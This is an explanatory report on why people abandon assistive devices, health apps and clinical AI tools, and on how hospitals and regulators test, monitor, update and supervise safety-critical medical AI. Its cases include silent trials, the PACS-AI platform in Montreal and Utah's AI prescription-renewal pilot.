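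Better technology may not have done much to stop people from giving up prosthetic arms. *Current rates of prosthetic usage in upper-limb amputees* (2020) reports a 44% rejection rate in Austria, with no significant difference between people who lost an arm before 2006 and those who lost one later. Most complained about comfort, and about half about weight. But the researchers sent their questionnaire to only 68 people, and the published counts imply that about 25 replied, so they could easily have missed a real improvement. *Upper limb prostheses*, a review from July 2026, also concludes that a decade of advances has not substantially changed the trend, but its wording is so close to the Austrian paper's that it probably relies on the same few people. The DEKA Arm paper, however, mentions some evidence that abandonment has fallen among American veterans.

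*Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids* (Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 studies with a total of 12,696 people and found that 38% did not use their hearing aids. The most common reasons were discomfort and a lack of noticeable benefit. Results differed greatly between studies, so the rate at any one clinic may be far from 38%.

People's stated reasons for abandoning a device can mislead. *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment* (Fuentes-López, Galaz-Mella and colleagues, 2024) reports on visits to 455 older people in Chile who had received a hearing aid free or at low cost from the public health system. About 18% had stopped using it. Of those, 42.5% said noisy situations bothered them and 12.5% said they didn't need it. Yet the risk of abandonment was 35% higher with each doubling of the distance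 from home to the centre that adjusted the hearing aids.

The questionnaire did not list distance as a reason, although people could add their own. Someone who lives far away might tick "noise" because nobody has readjusted the hearing aid. The study can't prove this, since people in remote areas differ in other ways, but it suggests that a local repair service could keep more people using their hearing aids than a better microphone would.

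Communication aids, which speak or display messages for people who can't talk, depend even more on other people. According to *Comparing and contrasting barriers in augmentative alternative communication use in nonspeaking autism*, up to half of users and families abandon or underuse them. *Telling tales* explains that everyday use relies on relatives, teachers and care staff who have had little or no training. When users fall back on yes-or-no signals or a paper board, as many do, the helper may be the one who gave up the device. These alternatives need no charging, and any helper can understand them.

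Abandonment rates can be low. In *Compliance With the Use of Low-Vision Aids in a Greek Population*, 74 of 75 people still used their aid a year later, and the one who had stopped had lost more sight. Most had simple optical aids, and 11 of the 74 used theirs only rarely, mainly because the aid helped only with reading.

### AI aids for sight and speech

AI can now describe a photograph to a blind person or read a menu aloud, through a phone or smart glasses, but almost nobody has measured how long people keep using it. In *From abandonment to adoption*, Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026) hypothesize that abandonment is high, partly because many apps come with no training, and recommend measuring continued use after 30, 90 and 365 days. Users can also lose a tool they like, as happened with Argus II and with Soundscape, a navigation app that Microsoft discontinued despite strong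 support from blind users.

Existing studies are mostly too short to measure continued use. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind people kept a diary of using the image-describing app Be My AI for ten days, but they had to submit at least 25 interactions, so the study can't show how often they would have opened the app without that requirement. *A Feasibility Study on a Portable Vision Device* describes a three-week test of OrCam, a small camera that attaches to glasses and reads text aloud. Three of the five people who completed the weekly phone calls found it difficult at first, and all five found it easy by the third call. But they had online support meetings, which someone who buys the device in a shop may not get.

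People can have a good first impression of a device and still not want to keep it. *Stargardt's Connected Research Network Inaugural Meeting* cites a study in which 60 people tried a headset that magnifies their view. Fewer than half said they would use it in daily life, and none bought one. In *Assessment of the Impact of a Head-mounted Augmented Reality Low Vision Aid*, one young person used a similar headset fairly often and saw considerably better with it but did not want to continue using it.

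The most detailed long-term study of an AI aid, *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024), followed only three people. All had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and used Project Relate, a free Google app that captions speech that is hard to understand. Each first recorded at least 500 phrases to train the app, which then predicted how many words it would get wrong. Cave filmed them talking to a friend or partner over periods of up to a year and counted the actual errors.

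| User (pseudonym) | Errors forecast by the app | Errors in conversation | Captions that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pam | 15–35% | 38–53% | 27–49% |
| Bob | 15–35% | 34–43% | 27–50% |
| Elsbeth | Under 15% | 31–35% | 13–40% |

The app had based its forecasts on generic phrases, but real conversation is full of names. After Pam recorded 50 names and other words that mattered to her, 24% of sentences with those words lost their meaning, down from 70%. But recording tired her, and Elsbeth hardly ever said the technical terms she had recorded.

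All three kept using the app with people they knew well but chose something else when mistakes mattered. Pam took a whiteboard to the doctor, and Elsbeth decided not to risk the captions with her university supervisor. Researchers who asked only whether the three still used the app would have counted three successes. Pam also blamed her own speech for the wrong captions, so she might not have named the software as the problem.

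People may also keep using a tool they dislike or find burdensome. In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 disabled people, many of whom kept using generative AI although they distrusted it. They put up with checking its answers and losing privacy because the alternative was often to go without help. However, 17 of the 20 had experience with generative AI, and people who had tried it once and given up were probably less likely to join.

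### Health apps inside and outside trials

Most people soon stop using health apps. In 2005 Gunther Eysenbach, who edited a journal on internet medicine, called this the "law of attrition" and distinguished between people who stop using the app and people who stop answering the researchers' questions. Many do both, so researchers often don't know how the people who quit are doing. Eysenbach suggested that use often stays high while people are curious, then falls steeply and levels off among a small group of committed users. He wanted researchers to report this curve as a result rather than see it as an embarrassment.

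One of his examples was MoodGYM, a free website that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy in five modules. More than a fifth of the people who used it in a trial, with weekly phone calls, completed all five modules, compared with fewer than 1% of people who found it on their own. Amit Baumel and colleagues later compared several mental health programmes and found that people used them about four times as much in trials as outside them. In a separate study of 93 popular mental health apps, they found that only about 3% of a typical app's users still opened it 30 days after installing it.

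That 3% shouldn't be applied to an app that a doctor prescribes, because many people who download a free app are only having a look. Trial participants have read an information sheet, filled in forms and agreed to take part, so the least interested people have dropped out before the trial starts.

Trials also keep participants going through reminders, payments and weekly calls. Even payments only for answering questionnaires give people a reason to come back, and a weekly call means somebody will notice if they stop. Abhishek Pratap and colleagues pooled data from eight smartphone health studies with about 110,000 participants, half of whom had stopped within about five and a half days. People whose own clinician had referred them stayed about 40 days longer, and those who were paid stayed about 22 days longer. The studies did not assign referral or payment at random, so the differences may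 partly reflect who joined which study. A clinic can easily copy the reminders, but the phone calls cost money, and few insurers will pay patients to use an app.

Looking only at people who finish a programme can be misleading. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 100 people with depression to an app and 100 to a waiting list. People on the waiting list improve by an average of 4 points on a symptom scale. In the app group, the 40 people who finish the programme improve by an average of 8 points, while the 60 who stop early improve by an average of 3.

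Effect among those who finish: 8 − 4 = 4 points

Average for everyone who started: (40 × 8 + 60 × 3) ÷ 100 = 5 points

Effect among everyone who started: 5 − 4 = 1 point

Comparing people who finish with a waiting list is unfair because the waiting list includes people who would have stopped early. Finishers may be more motivated or less ill, and some may have kept going because they were already feeling better.

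The second comparison is fair, but it requires knowing the outcomes of the 60 people. If they had stopped answering questions, the researchers would have to estimate those outcomes, and with 60% of the outcomes missing, the conclusion would depend mostly on the assumption used. Assuming no improvement would make the app look 0.8 points worse than the waiting list, while assuming the same 4-point improvement as the waiting list would make it look 1.6 points better.

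### Alerts, clicks and visible mistakes

Clinicians often can't remove a tool that their hospital has installed, but they can dismiss its alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 52.6% of more than 157,000 medication alerts in American outpatient care. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean either that clinicians are ignoring good advice or that they are correctly ignoring bad advice.

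The number of alerts also matters. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. This may be partly because patients with complicated problems trigger more reminders and leave less time for each. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same rules for warning about dangerous drug combinations. One hospital sorted the warnings by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Doctors there accepted 29% of the moderately serious warnings, compared with 10% at the other hospital. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with doctors paying more attention to alerts when they get fewer of them.

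The time taken by an extra click adds up when a doctor repeats it all day. Suppose that opening an AI result takes 20 seconds, a doctor sees 25 patients a day, and the result changes the treatment of one patient in 50. The doctor spends more than eight minutes a day opening results and gets one useful result every two days, after about 17 minutes of this work.

Mitesh Patel and colleagues found that generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98% when an American health system changed its prescribing software so that doctors had to tick a box to opt out of the generic version of a drug. Few doctors are likely to have cared strongly about the brand, so the effect would probably be smaller for advice they disagreed with.

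Trust can also fall after a single mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants who had seen an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. Doctors may well react similarly, though the participants were not clinicians making decisions about patients.

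A mistake affects trust only if somebody notices it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The very experienced radiologists among them classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Users can therefore lose confidence in a good tool that makes obvious mistakes and keep relying on a worse one whose mistakes are hard to see. A sepsis alarm can easily lose trust because every false alarm interrupts somebody, although a missed case may never be traced back to the software.

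Clinicians report a wider range of problems when researchers ask them directly. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 reviews and found that the common barriers for clinicians were a lack of time, little knowledge of AI, low confidence and fear of being replaced. Training, technical support and evidence of benefit at their own site helped. Neither this review nor the fieldwork in English hospitals shows which barrier matters most.

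### Answers that hospital staff rejected

Researchers can also look at what staff do with AI output instead of asking them about it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model built into the patient records of an academic medical center. Staff could ask it, for example, to summarise a patient's heart problems, then click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they rated 1,196 of their 74,729 interactions with it. The researchers removed follow-up questions and incomplete records, leaving 878 ratings, a third of which were rejections.

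| Who asked | Ratings | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 346 | 32.9% |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 31.7% |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 16.9% |
| Patient flow coordinators | 48 | 68.8% |
| Nurses who review the use of services | 18 | 61.1% |

The software seems to have suited some jobs much better than others. Patient flow coordinators, who arrange beds and transfers, rejected most of the answers they rated. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a summary left out the patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues plausibly suggest that physicians wanted more detail, but the table counts ratings rather than people, so one or two satisfied nurse practitioners could have given many of the 40.

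The rejection rate also varied with the underlying model. Staff rejected 46.6% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 25.5% of those from the newer GPT-4.1 mini, although the two models may have received different kinds of questions.

The researchers also trained a program to predict, before the model answered, whether staff would reject the answer. It predicted rejections better from the user's job, the department and the choice of model (AUROC 0.72) than from the wording of the question alone (0.62). This fits the view that the same software can succeed in one setting and fail in another. However, the predictions weren't good enough to prevent most bad answers. At a strict setting, the program would have withheld 25 answers, 22 of which staff rejected, but let through another 146 that they also rejected.

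The overall rejection rate is very uncertain because staff rated only 1.6% of the interactions. If they were satisfied with every answer they didn't rate, the true rate would be about 0.5% rather than a third. It could be higher than a third if busy staff closed bad answers without rating them. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the software often but seldom rated it, so the ratings include few opinions from some of its main users.

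A thumbs-down doesn't mean that the person stopped using the software. Someone who complains may still hope it will improve, while someone who has lost interest leaves no rating. To find out who gave up, the hospital would have to track each person's use from month to month and ask those who stopped why.

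## Running safety-critical AI beyond a pilot

After the pilot team leaves, a hospital can tell who has stopped using a tool, or whether the tool has become less accurate, only if somebody keeps checking. This matters most for safety-critical AI, where a mistake can seriously injure someone. The checking is part of the project during a pilot, but afterwards it needs its own staff and money, and somebody with the authority to switch the tool off.

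### From silent mode to wider use

A hospital can look for faults most safely while nobody is relying on the software. It can begin with stored cases, as Vestre Viken did with BoneView, and then move to silent-mode evaluation, in which the software runs on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Live cases can reveal problems that don't show up in stored ones, such as images that arrive late or in a new format.

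*The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict whether babies had a blocked kidney. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than guessing. Because doctors did not see the predictions during this trial, the failure harmed no one. The babies' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed since development. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases.

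A silent trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who can find the money, so small hospitals may struggle to run one. It also can't show whether clinicians will act on the AI's results. A hospital can learn that only by letting some clinicians use the AI.

| Stage | Who acts on the output | What the hospital should know before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Nobody | How accurate the software is on the hospital's own patients, including those it is likely to get wrong |
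| Silent mode | Nobody | Whether accuracy holds on live cases, and how often the software fails to run |
| Limited use with review | A few trained clinicians | Whether they act on correct results and catch wrong ones |
| Wider use | All the clinicians concerned | Whether results hold at each site and after each update |
| More autonomy | The software, in defined low-risk cases | Whether it hands over the cases it should, and how often its decisions cause harm |

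Running the AI in silent mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, would not have shown Google's team in Thailand that its rule for blurred photographs needed changing, or shown Penda that its clinicians in Nairobi needed coaching.

### Two heart models in Montreal

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Canadian team took models through these stages. PACS-AI is free, open-source software that a hospital runs on its own computers. It checks the hospital's image archive about once a minute, runs the appropriate models on new scans and shows the results in an image viewer, where clinicians can rate them. The team says six hospitals have the platform, though its list includes a university and an engineering school. Only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it mainly on current patients.

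One model, CathEF, estimates the ejection fraction from the X-ray video that cardiologists already record when they examine the coronary arteries. Doctors can get an estimate during the procedure, when an ultrasound often isn't available. CathEF first ran in silent mode, then displayed its estimates in the clinic, and then moved to monitored use. Among 207 patients at the two institutes, its AUROC for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less was 0.90.

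Results for a second model, DeepRV, show why a hospital should look beyond average performance. DeepRV assesses the right side of the heart, and its AUROC was 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. But in the team's supplementary figures, its AUROC was only 0.65 for this type of heart attack overall, and 0.55 when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. That artery supplies most of the right side of the heart, so the model performed worst in the patients for whom its assessment probably matters most.

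The platform started 607 analyses in Montreal between 6 June and 22 July 2026. Of these, 92 (15.2%) failed because the imaging study contained no suitable images. When a model hasn't run, the screen shows the reason, which is a useful safeguard because a clinician could otherwise mistake the absence of a warning for a normal result.

Over six months, clinicians went from consulting the software's results in about 50 procedures a month to about 110. The software was processing roughly 260 studies a month that summer, so clinicians were looking at perhaps four in ten. Of the 638 ratings they gave over 13 weeks, 78.1% were positive, and the most common complaint was that the model had missed something important. The ratings covered only 14.9% of reports, and clinicians were more likely to review flagged or disputed cases, so the 78.1% doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

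The team checks each model's files and documentation before it can reach clinicians, and in the echocardiogram models it found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan. It also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of a programming library. Each model therefore now comes with ten test examinations, which staff run at a new site to confirm that it gives the expected answers. Ten examinations can reveal a faulty installation but are too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

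Kadoury and colleagues conclude that the main constraint was the infrastructure to run, monitor and correct models, rather than the models' accuracy. This is believable because many of the failures they report were unrelated to how well a model interprets heart data. But they built the platform themselves, and they have not measured whether patients do better.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

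A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and change how they record diagnoses. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alarm in April 2020 after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the alarm began going off too often. Performance can also decline gradually. Sharon Davis and colleagues tested models that predict kidney injury on nine further years of data from US veterans' hospitals. The models increasingly overestimated patients' risk, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this because the models still ranked patients about as well as before.

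Short pilots miss such changes partly because they end too soon and partly because they include too few true cases. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number of cases it misses. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of true cases it needs:

((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 69

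If 1% of patients have the disease, 69 cases means about 6,900 patients. At 200 patients a week, that takes nearly 35 weeks.

A six-month pilot would include about 52 cases. If sensitivity had already dropped on the first day, the pilot would have about a 70% chance of detecting it. But a drop is more likely to come later, for example after a change of scanner. If it came halfway through and the hospital analysed all six months together, the chance would be only about one in three, and if it came after the pilot ended, the pilot couldn't detect it.

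The calculation also assumes that the hospital eventually learns about every case the tool missed, but it often doesn't, because patients whom the tool clears may have no further tests. If the hospital checked a random 10% of patients, it would take 345 weeks, or more than six years, to collect 69 true cases. Linking results to later diagnoses works better, as MASAI did with interval cancers, but the diagnoses may take years to appear. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their data would have enough cases in less than four weeks, though a good average could hide a serious problem at one of them.

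In the meantime, staff can track measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the share of patients flagged, the share of runs that fail, and the mix of patient ages and scanners. A sudden change is a reason to check whether accuracy has fallen, though it doesn't prove that it has. The PACS-AI team also monitors performance by age, sex and other characteristics. If a gap between groups exceeds a set limit, the model has to pass silent-mode testing again. If the team can't solve the problem, it withdraws the new version.

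No settled method exists for running safety-critical AI beyond a pilot. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, maps the studies instead of pooling their results because their methods and terms differ so much.

### Who does the monitoring and who pays

Manufacturers know their software best, but only the hospital can readily find out what happened to its patients. Many hospitals don't test the models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run these tests.

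Money is probably a large part of why safety-critical AI stalls after a pilot. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, find that the costs of introducing and monitoring AI fall heavily on health systems, and warn that rural clinics and community health centres could be left behind. These clinics could also end up with the least supervised tools, which would be worse for patients than having none.

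Suppliers could pay for monitoring through the licence fee, but they shouldn't be the only ones to judge the results. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products for reading eye images, and only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to fund the monitoring and the hospital, or a group of hospitals, to choose who does it. A public health service such as the NHS could also pay for monitoring centrally, which would let it pool cases and mean that each trust didn't have to build its own system.

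### Approving updates

An update can fix a model that has got worse, but it can also introduce new errors. In the US, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies for authorisation. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. A maker of ECG software might plan to retrain its model on recordings from another brand of machine, and release the new version only if it passes the agreed tests.

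*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Europe, where the medical device rules have no explicit equivalent. Manufacturers there handle minor changes through their own quality systems, but a change that affects safety or the intended use goes back to the certification body. The UK regulator intends to introduce change plans.

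The EU's AI Act allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn. It also sets duties for high-risk AI, including logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside certification. The later date applies to most AI medical devices. Until these duties apply, European hospitals can't rely on the Act to get monitoring from their suppliers and would have to ask for it in their contracts.

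A regulator's approval of an update also doesn't show that it works at a particular hospital. Staff should test each new version on a fixed set of local cases, including difficult ones, and keep the old version in case they need to go back to it. They also need to know which version they are running and which version the researchers tested, but only 27% of the studies of eye-imaging AI reported the version.

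### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI that takes over a decision from doctors. A state office can waive particular rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time. Under this scheme, Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

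The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how software handles prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software looks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. A doctor had to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

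The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that can cause dangerous rhythms.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. After these second reviews, 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one doctor. This figure is biased in the software's favor because only the disagreements got a second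 review. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

Legion Health's separate pilot for psychiatric drugs must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic would fail that test with either figure, though the two companies may count disagreements differently. Because doctors also disagree with each other, the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to report both how often the AI disagrees with doctors and how often doctors disagree among themselves. Comparing the two rates is a fairer test than a fixed percentage.

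When the software referred a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, reviewers judged the referral too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more cases. That could help patients, but the adjusted system would need to be tested again because the earlier agreement rates were measured on a more cautious version.

Agreement rates are also a poor measure of rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 250 reviews would have only a 22% chance of including at least one, and 1,250 reviews would have a 71% chance. Applying the 250-review minimum to each drug group helps, but dangerous renewals could still be too rare to show up before the software starts working alone.

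In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That reason justifies continuing the first phase, but it does not apply to the later ones. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

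*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot a measured step and cites doctor shortages and cost. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets because they can't get an appointment is also at risk. But about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so these results can't show how the software performs without a doctor.

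Utah is expanding the scheme anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One of the state's pilots lets AI diagnose and treat mild acne. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and if there is a severe adverse event, a doctor must go back to reviewing every decision. Acne is a sensible choice because most mistakes will do little lasting damage.

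### Who answers for errors

When a doctor uses assistive AI, a court will usually ask whether the doctor acted reasonably. That question is harder to answer when the software acts alone. In Utah's pilot, every prescription renewal carries a doctor's name and licence, even in the later phases when doctors check only a sample. A doctor can therefore be the official prescriber without having seen the request. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic has such a policy.

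Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. The RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI, if they publish how it works and where it fails. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue developers over defective AI. The RISE Act would leave more of the legal risk with doctors, who can't inspect or repair the model. That would give them a good reason not to use it, so protecting developers could slow adoption.

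The EU has chosen to hold manufacturers responsible. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it too hard for an injured person to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume that it was. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### When a supplier fails

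A device can outlast its maker, as Argus II users learned, and an English hospital trust lost its chest X-ray software when the supplier went bankrupt. Since January 2025, EU law has required manufacturers to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device if stopping could seriously harm patients. This helps when a company plans to withdraw a product, but a company that runs out of money may have no staff left to send the notice.

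Hospitals and insurers can ask for more protection against a supplier's failure before they buy. A third party can hold a copy of the software and its technical documents and release them if the supplier fails. Open-source software such as PACS-AI offers similar protection, provided the hospital can pay someone to maintain it. Regular practice with the tool switched off would also prepare staff for losing it. For an implant, the maker could set aside money for repairs, spare parts and technical advice to other doctors.

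In Utah, either side can end the Doctronic agreement at any time, for any reason. Renewals last 30 to 90 days, so some patients might have only a few days to find another prescriber. Requiring the company to renew prescriptions through its doctors for another 90 days would cost little and remove most of that risk.

### The cost of moving too early or too late

Early use of poor tools has done measurable harm. In Fenton's study, clinics that introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography did more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined widely used software that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software used past spending to estimate need, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were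 Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the software locally against patients' actual illnesses could have exposed the problem.

Delay can also do harm, but this is harder to measure because nobody records which patients a missing tool would have helped. The best evidence comes from trials such as one in Taiwan, where Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to receive warnings, or not, from software that uses ECGs to identify patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the other, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. If the effect is real, about 35 more patients would die at a hospital with 5,000 similar patients if it spent six months testing the software in silent mode instead of using it. But the confidence interval extends almost to no effect, and the result comes from a single trial.

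Hospitals can start using an AI system at different times, in random order. This lets them take the small steps that Narayanan and Kapoor favour and gather the evidence that CMS's "better than today" standard needs, because hospitals still waiting provide a comparison for those that have started. The early sites also get any benefit sooner. This approach would suit a sepsis alarm or the ECG warnings well, but autonomous prescribing less well, because the worst errors may be too rare for even a large comparison to detect.

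### Lessons for other safety-critical fields

Other industries already use some of these methods. Car makers can run driving software in the background while a person drives, then compare its decisions with the driver's. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering rides to the public. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators in any field need the power to withdraw permission for autonomous operation. The arithmetic of rare errors also applies across fields, as does the need to test each new version and plan for a supplier's failure.

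However, fields with fast, visible failures can move through the stages more quickly than most of medicine can, because a car crash is visible at once, while a missed cancer may go unnoticed for two years. Some of the obstacles in health care also come from how it is paid for. A factory that installs software to prevent accidents bears much of the cost of any accident, so it has its own reasons to pay for monitoring. An American clinic may earn a fee each time it runs a program but nothing for checking whether the program still works, and the savings from fewer errors go largely to insurers.
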